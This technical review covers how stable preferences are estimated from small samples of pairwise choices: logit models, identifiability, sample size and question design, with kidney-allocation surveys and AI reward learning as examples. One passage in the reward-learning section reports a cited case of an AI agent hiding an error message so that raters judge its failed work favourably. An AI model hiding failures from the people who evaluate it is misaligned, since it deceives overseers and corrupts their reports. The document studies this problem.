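# Estimating stable preferences from small samples of human choices: identifiability, sample size and checks

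## The basic model: utilities, weights and noisy choices

Researchers often infer what people value from what they choose. A respondent picks one of two options, and repeats this a few dozen times with different options. The researcher then fits a choice model, a formula that uses the options' features and the respondent's weights to calculate the probability that the respondent picks each option. An option's utility is a single score for how much the respondent favours it, and a weight is how much one unit of a feature adds to that score. The fitted weights quantify trade-offs that the respondent may never have spelled out, and they predict choices between options that the respondent never saw.

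Transport planners fit choice models to forecast how many commuters will take a rail line that has not opened yet. Marketing researchers use them to price products, health economists to find out how much benefit patients would give up to avoid a side effect, and psychologists to place judgements on a scale. In AI development, raters compare two answers from a language model, and developers train a second model to score answers so that the scores predict the raters' picks. In *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023) trace the formula derived in this section through work on chess, wine tasting, animal behaviour and language models.

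### One kidney, two patients

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) described two hypothetical kidney patients to each participant and asked which should have priority for the only available kidney. Each description gave eight features, including life years gained from the transplant, number of child dependents, years on the waiting list, past violent crimes and the chance of rejecting the organ. One session contained 60 such pairs. The study was motivated by the idea that software that helps to allocate organs could follow the values of the people it affects, if those values can be measured.

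The example here is a pair of patients from an earlier study, *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024). Patient A would gain 10 years of life, has one elderly dependent and has waited 5 years. Patient B would gain 20 years, has no dependents and has waited 3 years. The original patients also differed in weight and expected working hours, which the example leaves out. Participants found the choice hard and split 53 to 47 in favour of A.

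In the standard model, an option's utility is the sum of its features, each multiplied by a weight. For example, a hypothetical participant might have weights of 0.10 per life year, 0.40 per dependent and 0.15 per year of waiting.

| Feature | Patient A | Patient B | A minus B | Weight | Weight × difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life years gained | 10 | 20 | −10 | 0.10 | −1.00 |
| Dependents | 1 | 0 | +1 | 0.40 | +0.40 |
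| Years waiting | 5 | 3 | +2 | 0.15 | +0.30 |
| Total | | | | | −0.30 |

A's utility is 2.15 and B's is 2.45, so B's is higher by 0.30. The weights also give exchange rates. For this participant, one dependent counts as much as four life years, because 0.40 is four times 0.10.

A weighted sum is a strong assumption. It implies that the third dependent adds as much as the first, and that a dependent adds the same amount whether the patient stands to gain five years or 25. Researchers accept this because they have no workable alternative when data are scarce. The five features in the study by Boerstler and colleagues, each with four to six possible values, allow 2,880 patients and therefore about 4.1 million pairs, and researchers can ask about only a tiny fraction of them. If five weights govern preferences across all the pairs, 60 answers might be enough to learn something about those preferences.

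### From utility to a probability

A person who always chose the option with the higher utility would give the kidney to B every time, but real people's choices vary. Thurstone's *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927) starts from the observation that the same observer, comparing the same two things on successive occasions, gives different answers. Thurstone modeled this by letting the perceived value of each thing fluctuate from moment to moment. The logistic choice rule rests on the same idea.

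Let V(A) and V(B) be the two weighted sums. When the person chooses, the model adds a random disturbance to each sum, independent of the other, and the person picks the option with the larger total. A convenient distribution for the disturbances is the Gumbel distribution, under which a disturbance falls below any value x with probability exp(−exp(−x)).

Suppose A's total comes out at some number u. B's total then falls below u with probability exp(−exp(V(B) − u)). The probability density of A's total at u is exp(V(A) − u) × exp(−exp(V(A) − u)). Multiplying these two expressions and integrating over every possible u gives

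P(A) = exp(V(A)) / [exp(V(A)) + exp(V(B))]

Dividing P(A) by P(B) gives the odds of choosing A, and the denominators cancel. Taking the logarithm leaves

ln [P(A) / P(B)] = V(A) − V(B) = sum over features of weight × (A's value − B's value)

The log odds of choosing A equal the utility of A minus the utility of the other option. Keswani and colleagues apply this rule to each participant. Statisticians call it the Bradley–Terry model, and economists call it the logit model.

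In the worked pair, the log odds are −0.30, the odds are exp(−0.30) = 0.74, and the probability of choosing A is 0.74 / 1.74, or 43 percent. A second dependent for A raises the log odds to +0.10 and the probability to 52 percent. An extra dependent always multiplies the odds by exp(0.40), about 1.5, but its effect on the probability depends on the starting probability. If A already had a 95 percent chance of being chosen, an extra dependent would raise it only to 97 percent.

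The formula also leaves out the noise scale, which measures how far a person's choices scatter around those their utilities alone would produce. The utility difference should be divided by this scale, which the example set to 1. Halving the scale changes the log odds to −0.60 and lowers A's chance to 35 percent. As the scale approaches zero, B's chance of being chosen approaches 100 percent.

*The Scientific Contributions of James Heckman and Daniel McFadden* (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2000) contrasts how psychologists and economists have interpreted the noise. For psychologists such as Thurstone, choice itself is probabilistic. For the economist Daniel McFadden, each individual chooses deterministically, and the randomness reflects what the analyst does not know about the person and the options. The formula is the same either way. However, when a person is asked the same question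 again, their answer may change if the noise is in the person, but should stay the same if the noise is only the analyst's ignorance of some fixed fact about them.

The choice of the Gumbel distribution hardly matters for pairs. Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, notes that Thurstone's model, which uses normally distributed noise, makes virtually identical predictions for them. He also proved that some other noise distributions lead to exactly the same rule for pairs as the Gumbel does, so we cannot tell which of these distributions produced the answers in a study that shows only two options at a time.

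Thurstone published his version of the model in 1927. A year later the mathematician Ernst Zermelo worked out the logistic version to rate chess players, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952. In 1959 the psychologist Duncan Luce derived the same formula from the axiom that the odds between two options should not depend on which other options are available. McFadden connected it to the economic theory of utility in 1974 and let utility depend on features such as travel time and cost. According to the textbook chapter *Logit* (2009), he also completed a proof that Gumbel-type noise produces the formula and that the formula implies such noise. Yellott's exceptions do not contradict this proof, because they disappear once people also choose among three options.

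### Fitting the weights

A researcher has the features and the answers and must estimate the weights from them. The usual tool is the likelihood, which is the probability of the person's answers under the model with a candidate set of weights.

Maximum-likelihood fitting chooses the weights that make the observed answers most probable. Suppose a participant sees ten pairs of patients who are identical except that one has one more dependent, and favours that patient in seven of the ten. If the weight on dependents were zero, each answer would be a coin toss, and the probability of this exact sequence of answers would be 0.5¹⁰, or 0.00098. With a weight of 0.40, the model gives each pick of the patient with the extra dependent a probability of 0.60, and the likelihood of the sequence rises to 0.0018. The likelihood peaks at 0.0022 when the weight is 0.85, where the model's probability equals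 the observed 70 percent, and falls at higher weights.

With eight features, the computer searches over eight weights together. It uses the logarithm of the likelihood, which turns a long product into a sum. For this model, the log-likelihood has no lower peaks where the search could get stuck. This method is called logistic regression, and any statistics package can run it. Keswani and colleagues ran a separate regression for each participant.

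The peak in the example is flat. A weight of 0.85 makes the answers only 2.3 times as probable as a weight of zero does, which is weak evidence that dependents count at all. If the same person, with the same weights, answered ten new questions of the same kind, the count might by chance be six or eight, and the estimate would then be 0.41 or 1.39. The standard error measures how much the estimate typically varies, as its standard deviation over many such repetitions. Software calculates it from how sharply the likelihood falls on either side of the peak. Here it is about 0.69, and the usual 95 percent interval, two standard errors either way, runs from −0.5 to 2.2. Twenty-eight picks out of 40 would give the same estimate with half the standard error, because the standard error shrinks in proportion to the square root of the number of answers.

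Samples per person are still small. Thurstone assumed an observer who compares each pair often enough to yield a proportion, and he could imagine someone lifting a weight several hundred times. Moral and medical questions are poorly suited to that much repetition. Time is probably less of an obstacle than attention and willingness to return. Participants in the study by Boerstler and colleagues took a median of five to seven seconds on the pairs they saw repeatedly, so 60 pairs would take several minutes. But of the 1,227 people who passed every attention check in the study by Keswani and colleagues, only 404 completed at least three sessions and 132 completed all five. Boerstler and colleagues note that most surveys of this kind question each person only once.

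### Four questions about a fitted weight

The standard error reported with a fitted weight helps answer only one of four separate questions about the estimate, but readers tend to take a small standard error as evidence that the estimate is good overall.

- Is the weight identifiable? That is, would unlimited data of this kind pin it down to one value, if the model were true? If the gap in waiting time between the two patients is always exactly a fifth of the gap in life years, no number of answers can separate the weights on those two features.
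- Is it precisely estimated? Seven picks out of ten leave the weight on dependents anywhere between −0.5 and 2.2.
- Is it stable over time? A participant whose weight on dependents is 0.8 this week and 0.1 a fortnight later has no single weight to report, however many questions each session contains.
- Is the model right? Someone who cares whether a patient has any dependents, and does not care how many, has no weight per dependent, though the software will print one.

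Asking the same person more questions of the same kind makes the estimated weights more precise, but it can't separate the effects of two features that always move together or show whether the weights are stable. Separating the features requires pairs in which they vary independently. Testing stability requires a second session, and even then a changed answer is weak evidence that the person's preferences have changed. In the worked pair, the participant picks A 43 percent of the time, so two independent presentations of that pair would produce conflicting answers almost half the time even if the weights stayed the same. Keswani and colleagues report that participants reversed themselves on 6 to 20 percent of repeated scenarios, on average, which could reflect noise, new preferences or a mixture.

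The hardest question to settle is whether the model is right, because a wrong model can predict well. In the early 1970s McFadden's team surveyed commuters around San Francisco and forecast that BART, a rail system then under construction, would carry 6.3 percent of work trips. The official forecast was about 15 percent, and the observed share in 1975 was 6.2 percent. McFadden later wrote in ACCESS Magazine that the team had been right partly for the wrong reasons. It had overestimated how far people would walk to public transport and how many would keep using buses once the trains ran. The model was good enough for forecasting the total, but it would have misled a planner deciding whether stations needed car parks.

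Researchers can also ask people for their reasons. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), interviewers first asked participants which patient features should matter. They then built a pair in which two of those features favoured opposite patients, and encouraged participants to explain their choice. If a participant said that what mattered was having "any dependents at all", this would show that a model should not add weight for each dependent, which a list of choices might never reveal.

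## Working out what the choices cannot reveal

A researcher can check whether weights are identifiable before recruiting anyone, because the check needs only the choice model and the planned questions. The researcher looks for different sets of weights that give the same choice probability on every question, then decides whether the differences between them matter for the study.

### Utility has no natural zero and no natural unit

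If the participant in the kidney example valued every patient 5 points more, A's utility would rise from 2.15 to 7.15 and B's from 2.45 to 7.45. The gap would still be −0.30, so the chance of choosing A would still be 43 percent. Choices depend only on differences in utility, so they cannot show whether a participant thinks well of both patients or badly of both.

Anything that is the same for both options therefore drops out of the model. SAS's *The BCHOICE Procedure*, the manual for a statistical program, gives the example of a commuter who can drive or take the bus. The commuter's age is the same either way, so a researcher can estimate how age changes the appeal of the bus relative to the car, but not a separate weight for age under each option. The program issues a warning if a variable never differs between the options. In the kidney survey, a respondent's own age could enter the model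 only in combination with a patient feature, for example if older respondents put more weight on life years.

The unit of utility is just as arbitrary. Suppose one person has weights of 1 and 2 and a noise scale of 1, and another has weights of 2 and 4 and a noise scale of 2. If option A is ahead by one unit on both features, the utility gap is 3 for the first person and 6 for the second, but dividing by the noise scale gives 3 for both. The two people's scaled gaps are equal on every possible question, so their choice probabilities are identical.

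Software avoids the problem by fixing the noise at a standard size, so a fitted weight is the underlying weight divided by the noise scale. The standard size differs between models. In the logit model, each option's noise term has a variance of about 1.6. A model that sets this variance to 1 will produce weights smaller by a factor of about 1.3 for the same behaviour.

When researchers compare groups, a difference in noise can look like a difference in values. Suppose nurses have fitted weights of 0.10 per life year, 0.40 per dependent and 0.15 per year of waiting, and students have 0.05, 0.20 and 0.075. The students may care half as much about everything, or they may have exactly the nurses' values and twice the noise. Both would produce the same figures. Ratios of weights are safe to compare because the noise scale cancels. In both groups, one dependent counts as much as four life years.

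Joffre Swait and Jordan Louviere gave marketing researchers a test for this problem in 1993. The researcher first fits each group separately, estimating six numbers in the example, and then fits both groups together with one shared set of weights and a ratio of the noise scales, estimating four. If twice the drop in log-likelihood exceeds 5.99, the usual 5 percent threshold for two fewer numbers, the groups probably make different trade-offs. A smaller drop is compatible with a difference in noise alone, but it does not show that the students were careless, because students who cared half as much and answered just as carefully would give the same data.

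The same ambiguity affects comparisons between individuals. *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model* reports that some choice modellers argue that much of the variation between consumers consists of all weights rising or falling proportionally, which would mean that some people simply choose more randomly. The paper fits 10 data sets with a model that allows both this kind of variation and independent variation in each weight. Such a model can estimate how much of the variation is proportional, but calling that part noise is still an interpretation.

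### Features that always move together

Even with the unit fixed, a poor choice of questions can make the weights unrecoverable. To check for this, the researcher writes the planned questions as a matrix, with one row for each pair, one column for each feature, and A's value minus B's value in each cell. With unlimited answers, the researcher would know the log odds for every row, which equal the weighted sum of its cells. These linear equations have exactly one solution for the weights if the matrix has full column rank (the rank condition), meaning that no column is a weighted sum of the others.

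The following design fails it:

| Pair | Life years | Dependents | Years waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −10 | +1 | −2 |
| 2 | +5 | +1 | +1 |
| 3 | +15 | −1 | +3 |
| 4 | −5 | +2 | −1 |

The waiting column is always a fifth of the life-years column. The example participant has weights of 0.10, 0.40 and 0.15. Someone who ignores waiting and has weights of 0.13, 0.40 and 0 would have the same log odds on all four pairs. So would someone who counts waiting against a patient and has weights of 0.16, 0.40 and −0.15. We therefore cannot tell from the answers whether the participant counts a long wait for or against a patient.

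Changing one value in the design makes the weights identifiable. If A has waited two years longer than B in pair 4, instead of one year less, the three people choose A 65, 54 and 43 percent of the time. However, one informative pair out of four provides little evidence for estimating the weights. Even when a design meets the rank condition, very different weights can give nearly the same predictions, which is called empirical underidentification.

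Any statistics package can calculate the rank of a matrix, and researchers can use it to detect several common mistakes. Estimating eight weights requires at least eight different pairs, so 60 answers to seven pairs are not enough. If a survey describes the chance of rejection as low, medium or high and the model has a separate weight for each, the three columns sum to zero in every row, and the researcher must set one of the weights to zero. Researchers should also include columns for alternative theories of how the respondent chooses. If every patient has either no dependents or one, a column for the number of dependents is identical to a column for having any dependents, so the choices cannot distinguish the two theories. Adding patients with two dependents makes the columns differ.

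### How much comes from the assumed noise

In the standard model, a person who picks A 73 percent of the time has a utility gap of 1, measured in units of noise, and a person who picks A 88 percent of the time has a gap of 2. The second gap is twice the first because the model assumes a logistic curve, which the choices alone do not establish. With normally distributed noise, the same percentages imply a ratio of 1.9. With Cauchy noise, which has extreme values far more often, they imply a ratio of 2.9. Both people prefer A under all three distributions, but the estimated strength of their preferences depends on which distribution is assumed.

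Even the direction of a preference depends on an assumption. Suppose that A's utility exceeds B's by 1 on 70 percent of occasions and falls short by 4 on the other 30 percent. The person usually picks A, yet B's utility is higher by 0.5 on average. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2018), in *Time Will Tell*, show that lopsided noise of this kind can always reconcile a majority of picks for one option with a higher average utility for the other. Their analysis implies a ladder of assumptions, each of which makes more of the preference recoverable:

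| Assumption about the noise | What unlimited choices establish |
|---|---|
| None | Nothing about average utilities |
| Symmetric around zero | Which option the person prefers in each pair asked |
| Same distribution in every pair | Also the order of two options that were each compared with a third |
| Known distribution, such as the logistic | Also the size of each utility gap, in units of noise |

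A study's result can depend on what it assumes about noise. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues cite a data set on risky choices in which models that departed from expected utility theory, the standard theory of choice under risk, did better when the noise was assumed to be the same size on every question, but had no advantage when it was allowed to vary.

Response times can replace some of these assumptions, because people decide faster when the gap in utility is larger. In the lopsided example, the picks of B come from large gaps and should be fast. If they are slow, that explanation is wrong. The formal test counts how many times the person has picked each option within one second, two seconds and so on. If B's count doesn't exceed A's at any time limit, A's average utility is at least as high as B's, whatever the shape of the noise. The test requires many answers to the same pair, so it suits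 a laboratory task better than a survey in which each pair appears once or twice. It also requires differences in reading time to be small or unrelated to the choice.

### Estimating weights without a noise distribution

In 1975 the economist Charles Manski proposed the maximum score method, which estimates weights by picking those that correctly predict the most answers. It relies on a much weaker assumption than the logistic rule. It assumes only that people are more likely to choose the option with the higher utility, and equally likely to choose either option when the utilities are equal. The amount of noise can differ greatly between questions.

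Majority answers alone give a less precise estimate. Suppose a participant values one dependent at four life years. The survey asks whether an extra dependent outweighs a loss of three life years, and whether it outweighs a loss of five. The participant usually answers yes to three and no to five. Every exchange rate between three and five predicts those majorities, so even unlimited answers to the two questions would only show that the rate lies in that range. If the participant answered yes 52.5% of the time to three and 47.5% of the time to five, the logit model would estimate the rate at exactly four, but only because it assumes that the noise has the same distribution on both questions.

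*Finite Sample Inference for the Maximum Score Estimand* (Rosen and Ura, 2019) sets out the conditions under which Manski's method recovers a single set of weights, once the unit is fixed. The rank condition must hold, and at least one feature must vary continuously over a wide range. The method's error shrinks only with the cube root of the number of answers, so halving the error takes eight times as many answers, compared with four times as many for the logit model.

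Because any survey has finitely many questions, Rosen and Ura define a "finite sample identified set" as the weights that would remain possible even if the researcher knew the exact choice probabilities on those questions. Before running the survey, a researcher can calculate an example by assuming some true weights, working out which option is more likely to be chosen in each planned question, and searching for other weights that favor the same options.

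Adding a question about a loss of exactly four life years should settle the rate in the example, because the participant would choose each option half the time. Maximum score cannot use this information properly, because in any sample with an odd number of answers, one option will be chosen more often. The method will then place the rate between three and four or between four and five, depending on which option that is. More answers do not stop the estimate from jumping between the two ranges. Khan, Komarova and Nekipelov (2026), in *Random Set Quantile Estimation of Partially Identified Discrete Response Models*, prove that this can happen whenever all features take separate values, as they do in most choice surveys. Their remedy keeps only the weights that fall inside the estimated range, including its endpoints, in well over half of all possible samples. In the example, this leaves only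 the value four, because it is an endpoint of both ranges.

These methods still assume that utility is a weighted sum of features. *Preference Identification* (2018) drops that assumption and proves that, under fairly general conditions, any ranking of the options that fits enough pairwise choices will be close to the person's true ranking. Recovering a utility function is harder. In *Recovering Utility*, Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2023) give an example in which every estimate ranks all gambles correctly, yet the estimates converge to the wrong function. After k questions, the researcher's estimate is the true utility divided by k, plus a constant. As k grows, the estimates get flatter and approach the utility function of someone who is indifferent between everything. Fixing the utility of two sums of money, say 0 for nothing and 1 for 100 dollars, would prevent this.

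Chambers and colleagues also prove that, for gambles over money, enough choices recover both a person's ranking and their utility function, including their attitude to risk, provided the person always prefers more money to less. This holds even if the person makes mistakes, as long as they are always more likely to pick the option they prefer, by some minimum margin. The proof relies on everyone agreeing that more money is better, but people do not agree in this way about several of the patient features in the kidney survey.

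### When the ambiguity matters

Ambiguity about the weights is harmless if every candidate set leads to the same decision. The three sets of weights that fitted the faulty four-pair design also agree on any new pair in which the waiting gap is a fifth of the life-years gap. A hospital that saw only such pairs could use any of the three. The first pair with a different ratio would be a problem, because the three sets could then lead to different decisions.

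*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) analyses the same problem for AI systems that learn from human behaviour or judgements. Such a system learns a reward function, which assigns a number to each step according to the current state, the action and the next state. A trajectory is a whole sequence of steps, and its return is the sum of its rewards, with later rewards counting for less. The human data may be expert demonstrations or comparisons between trajectories. The usual model for comparisons is the logistic rule, with returns in place of utilities.

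Potential shaping is one of two kinds of change to a reward function that are especially hard to detect. It assigns every state a number, called its potential, and at each step adds to the reward the discounted potential of the new state minus the potential of the old one. Over a whole trajectory these amounts cancel, apart from the potential of the starting state. The total reward of every trajectory from the same start therefore changes by the same amount, which leaves choices between them unchanged, much as adding a constant to both patients' utilities does.

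The other is redistribution of reward between outcomes. Suppose an action leads left or right with equal probability, and the true reward is 0 for left and 10 for right. Swapping the two rewards keeps the average at 5, so an expert who plans ahead would behave the same under both.

| Human data, in unlimited amounts | Changes to the reward that leave the data the same |
|---|---|
| An expert who always acts optimally | Any change that keeps the same best actions in every state |
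| An expert who acts noisily, with better actions likelier | Potential shaping; redistribution between the outcomes of an action |
| Comparisons of whole trajectories with logistic noise | Potential shaping with equal potential at every starting state; any change to steps that the system can never reach |
| Comparisons of whole trajectories without noise | The changes that logistic comparisons miss, multiplication of all rewards by a positive number, and possibly others |

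Noisy comparisons are more informative than perfect ones here, because the frequency of mistakes shows how close two returns are. Skalse and colleagues assume the noise scale is known and warn that the result depends heavily on the exact form of the noise. If the scale is unknown, logistic comparisons cannot reveal whether all rewards have been multiplied by a positive number either.

Most of this ambiguity is harmless if the system will work in the environment where it learned. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) explains that, for logistic comparisons, the choice probabilities determine the difference in return between any two trajectories. They therefore determine all returns up to a constant, which does not affect which behaviour is best. Comparisons without noise are an exception when actions have uncertain results. For example, knowing that a person ranks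 three outcomes as good, middling and bad does not show whether they would choose the middling one over an even chance of the other two.

The argument also fails if the rater sees only part of what happened. Lang and colleagues describe an AI agent that installs software and hides an error message. The rater assumes all went well and prefers the hidden failure to a visible one. Even with unlimited comparisons of this kind, the system learns how good its work looks to the rater, which may differ from how good it is.

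Reusing a reward function in a new setting is riskier. In the left-or-right example, suppose the action leads right 90 percent of the time in the new environment. Its average reward is then 9 under the true reward function and 1 under the swapped one. Skalse and colleagues prove that if redistribution leaves the data unchanged, the learned reward can imply any average for every action whose outcome probabilities have changed. Comparisons of trajectories avoid this problem because the rater sees which outcome occurred, but they give no information about steps that were unreachable in training and become reachable later. Collecting data in several environments should reduce the ambiguity, in the same way as varying waiting time separately from life years.

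### Mixtures of different kinds of people

Researchers sometimes know only what share of people picked each option and want to work out how many people of each type there are. In *Identifying Behavioral Types*, Kops, Manzini and colleagues (2026) study when these shares determine the mix of types. They assume that the researcher knows which options each type might pick, but not how often.

Suppose a survey lets respondents give the kidney to A, give it to B or toss a coin. People of one type always pick A, people of a second type pick A or the coin, and people of a third type might pick any of the three. The researcher can match each type to a different option that it might pick, with the first type matched to A, the second to the coin and the third to B. Kops and colleagues prove that if such a matching exists, two different mixes of types will produce different shares of respondents choosing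 each option, except at coincidental values of the types' choice probabilities. If only one matching is possible, as here, there are no exceptions. If the second type never used the coin, the first two types would both always pick A, so no matching would exist and the researcher could not tell from the shares how many people belonged to each. This is the same rank condition as before, applied to types instead of features.

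The theorem takes each type's choice probabilities as given, and a researcher who does not know them cannot work out the mix of types from a single occasion. Suppose 58 percent of people choose A over B. If one type picks A 70 percent of the time and the other 40 percent, then 60 percent of people belong to the first type. If the first type picks A 90 percent of the time and the other still picks it 40 percent, then only 36 percent belong to the first type.

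Observing the same people on several occasions helps because it shows which answers go together. With two types and two options, the unknowns are the mix of types and each type's probability of picking A on each occasion. One occasion supplies one independent share for three unknowns, and two occasions supply three for five, so neither is enough to recover them all. Three occasions produce eight possible sequences of answers, and so seven independent shares for seven unknowns. Kops and colleagues show that three occasions are enough to recover both the mix and the choice probabilities, again apart from coincidental values, provided the types differ enough in what they might pick.

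For two types, "enough" means that the researcher can match them to different options on each occasion. The sufficient condition for three types is more demanding, and three occasions with two options each do not meet it. The results also don't label the types, so if 60 percent of people follow one pattern and 40 percent another, the researcher has to work out from the patterns which type is which.

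All of this assumes that each person's type stays the same, which is false if their values change between sessions. It also assumes that a person's answers are independent given their type, so it doesn't hold for someone who remembers an earlier answer and repeats it.

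## Choosing questions that separate one preference from another

Questions can meet the rank condition and still leave the weights almost unknown. A researcher can detect this empirical underidentification before collecting data, usually with the Fisher information, which measures how much a planned question would narrow down the weights.

### How much one choice reveals

Let x be the list of feature differences in a pair, A's values minus B's, and let p be the probability that the respondent picks A. In the logit model, the Fisher information of one choice is

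p(1 − p) × x xᵀ

The outer product x xᵀ is a square table in which each cell is the difference on one feature times the difference on another. If A would gain four fewer life years than B and has one more dependent, the cells are 16, −4, −4 and 1. The researcher multiplies each planned question's table by the probabilities of the two possible choices, adds up the results and inverts the total. The inverse approximates the variances and covariances of the estimated weights, and the square roots of the variances are the standard errors. For ten pairs that differ only by one dependent, with a 70 percent chance of picking the patient who has more, the total is 10 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 2.1, so the standard error is 1/√2.1, or 0.69, as in the earlier example.

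The formula follows from how an answer changes the estimate. If an answer counts as 1 for A and 0 for B, the slope of its log-likelihood is (answer − p) × x, so a predictable answer hardly changes the weights. Fisher information is the variance of this slope, and a yes-or-no answer has variance p(1 − p).

This factor is 0.25 when the respondent is equally likely to pick either option, 0.09 when the split is 90 to 10, and 0.01 when it is 99 to 1. With the same feature differences, 25 questions with a 99-to-1 split give about as much information as one with an even split. Inattention also makes answers less informative. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) shows that halving a respondent's sensitivity to utility differences divides by four the maximum information that one answer can give about a utility gap.

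However, the feature differences matter as much as the odds. *Reviving The Classics* (2025), which uses the formula to pick pairs of AI answers for people to compare, points out that a good comparison needs both large differences and an uncertain outcome, and these can conflict. Suppose a participant has a weight of 0.40 per dependent and two patients differ only in their number of dependents. With one extra dependent, the split is 60 to 40 and the information is 0.24. With three, the split widens to 77 to 23, but the information rises to 1.6. The information peaks at 2.7 with six extra dependents and then falls.

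When two features favour opposite patients, the patients can differ greatly on both and the participant can still be equally likely to choose either. If the same participant has a weight of 0.10 per life year, three extra dependents exactly offset 12 fewer life years. But to pick the number 12, the researcher would already have to know that the participant values one dependent as much as four life years, which is what the study is trying to find out.

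Even with that knowledge, a good survey includes some moderately lopsided questions as well as even ones. If every question were even, someone with weights of 1.0 and 4.0 would also split evenly on all of them, so the answers could not show how large the weights are relative to the noise. But if one patient had three extra dependents and no fewer life years than the other, one of these two people would pick that patient 77 percent of the time and the other would do so practically always.

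### Designs that depend on a guess

A D-efficient design is a set of questions chosen to make the determinant of the total Fisher information large. A larger determinant means that a smaller region of weights fits the answers well. The determinant also accounts for correlations between the estimates, which the separate standard errors do not. Software typically starts with a random set of questions and replaces questions until no replacement improves the determinant.

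In ordinary linear regression, the researcher can work out the best design before seeing any answers. In a choice model, the best design depends on the choice probability p, which depends on the unknown weights, so the researcher has to guess them first. For example, if the researcher guesses that a dependent is worth four life years, half the questions could ask whether an extra dependent outweighs a loss of three life years, and the other half could ask about a loss of five.

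| Respondent's weights (life year, dependent) | Chance of yes at three years | Chance of yes at five years | Answers needed for the same overall precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 4, as guessed | 73% | 27% | 1× |
| 1 and 8 | 99% | 95% | 11× |

If a respondent values a dependent at eight life years, asking about losses of seven and nine would remove the penalty. A researcher who doesn't know which kind of respondent to expect can run a pilot, or choose the design that does best on average over a range of plausible weights. The researcher can also guess zero for every weight, but this implies that respondents are equally likely to choose either patient in every question. The software then tends to pick pairs with large differences regardless of direction, and may include pairs in which one patient is better on every feature.

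Developers of AI systems face the same problem when they pay people to compare answers. *Reviving The Classics* includes a version of the D-efficient criterion that adds a constant for prior knowledge, which keeps the determinant above zero even when there are fewer different comparisons than weights. *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation* extends optimal designs to questions in which people judge lists of answers.

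### When risk-averse and risk-seeking people choose alike

Risky choice provides a well-documented case of an identifiable model that is hard to estimate. Olschewski, Sirotkin and Rieskamp (2022), in *Empirical underidentification in estimating random utility models*, studied choices between lotteries with a model that has only two unknowns. The utility of an amount of money x is x raised to the power α, and a lottery's expected utility is the average over its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The chance of choosing lottery Y over lottery X is

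P(Y) = 1 / [1 + exp(−θ × (EU(Y) − EU(X)))]

The risk parameter α is below 1 for risk-averse people and above 1 for risk-seeking people. A person with α = 0.8 usually takes 50 for certain over an even chance of 100 or nothing, while a person with α = 1.2 usually gambles. The consistency parameter θ is the inverse of the noise scale, so a person with a higher θ chooses the option with lower utility to them less often.

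Two questions should in principle be enough to determine two unknowns. Olschewski and colleagues took these two from a question set that researchers often use:

| Question | One lottery | The other lottery |
|---|---|---|
| A or B | A: 37% chance of 18, otherwise 41 | B: 2% chance of 8, otherwise 56 |
| C or D | C: 76% chance of 27, otherwise 47 | D: 12% chance of 29, otherwise 45 |

A risk-averse person with α = 0.8 and θ = 0.12 and a risk-seeking person with α = 1.2 and θ = 0.0188 both pick B about 74 percent of the time and D about 63 percent. Their exact probabilities differ by less than one percentage point, and it would take more than 10,000 answers to the question about A and B to tell them apart reliably. The questions are uninformative because B and D pay far more on average than the alternatives (55 against 32, and 43 against 32), so both people prefer them and choose otherwise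 only because of noise.

A change in θ can offset a change in α because raising α stretches the utility scale. A prize of 100 has a utility of 40 when α is 0.8 and 251 when it is 1.2. The utility gaps between options also grow, and a smaller θ brings the choice probabilities back to where they were. A risk-averse person (α = 0.8) values an even chance of 80 or 20 at about 48, and a risk-seeking person (α = 1.2) values it at about 52. Suppose θ is 1 for both, and each chooses between the gamble and a sure amount two units below their own valuation. The risk-averse person gambles 68 percent of the time and the risk-seeking person 99 percent. The risk-seeking person's θ would have to fall to 0.15 for them to gamble 68 percent of the time too. Comparing θ between people with different risk attitudes is therefore meaningless unless the researcher first puts their utilities on a common scale.

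#### Three sets of 60 questions

To measure the resulting estimation error, Olschewski and colleagues simulated people with α of 0.8 or 1.2 who chose the option with the higher utility about 80 percent of the time, roughly as real people do. Each simulated person answered 60 questions. The researchers fitted the model to the answers, compared the estimates with the true values, and repeated this 10,000 times for each of three question sets.

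The random set used amounts and probabilities drawn at random. The no-dominance set, which other studies have used, left out pairs in which one lottery was plainly better or paid on average at least twice as much as the other. The switching set, which was new, included a pair only if the preferred lottery changed somewhere between α = 0.2 and α = 2.8, so that every answer would help locate α. It also covered a range of differences in average payoff and riskiness.

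| Question set | Average error in α | Estimates of α off by more than 0.2 | Average error in θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 46% | 72% | 447% |
| No-dominance | 21% | 42% | 168% |
| Switching | 12% | 17% | 76% |

An error of more than 0.2 can make a risk-averse person appear risk-seeking, or the reverse. This happened in roughly 35 percent of the simulations with random questions. Every simulation used the same number of answers, so the difference comes entirely from the questions.

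The errors in θ are so large partly because some simulated people happened to answer with almost perfect consistency, which pushed the estimate far too high. The estimates of α and θ also had a correlation of about −0.7 and a rank correlation of about −0.9, so when the estimate of α was too high, the estimate of θ was usually too low.

Researchers can get most of the benefit from an existing question set. Olschewski and colleagues also scored each set by how much the predicted choices differed, on average, between two randomly drawn pairs of parameter values. The switching set scored 191, the no-dominance set 86 and the random set 40. A standard list of ten questions published by Charles Holt and Susan Laury in 2002, rescaled and asked six times, scored 172.

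#### What rescaling utility fixes and costs

The correlation between the estimates suggests a remedy at the fitting stage, which is to rescale utility so that its range no longer depends so heavily on α. Olschewski and colleagues tested four ways of doing this:

- squeezing all the expected utilities in the question set into the range from 0 to 1;
- squeezing the amounts of money into that range before raising them to a power;
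- converting each lottery's expected utility back into an equivalent sum of money;
- dividing each utility gap by the spread of utilities in the two lotteries.

All four nearly removed the correlation. With the switching questions, the error in θ fell from 76 to about 25 percent, but none noticeably improved the estimate of α. Squeezing the utilities roughly doubled the error in α, from 12 to 26 percent. Dividing by the spread left the error in α at 12 percent with the switching questions but raised it from 21 to 34 percent with the no-dominance questions.

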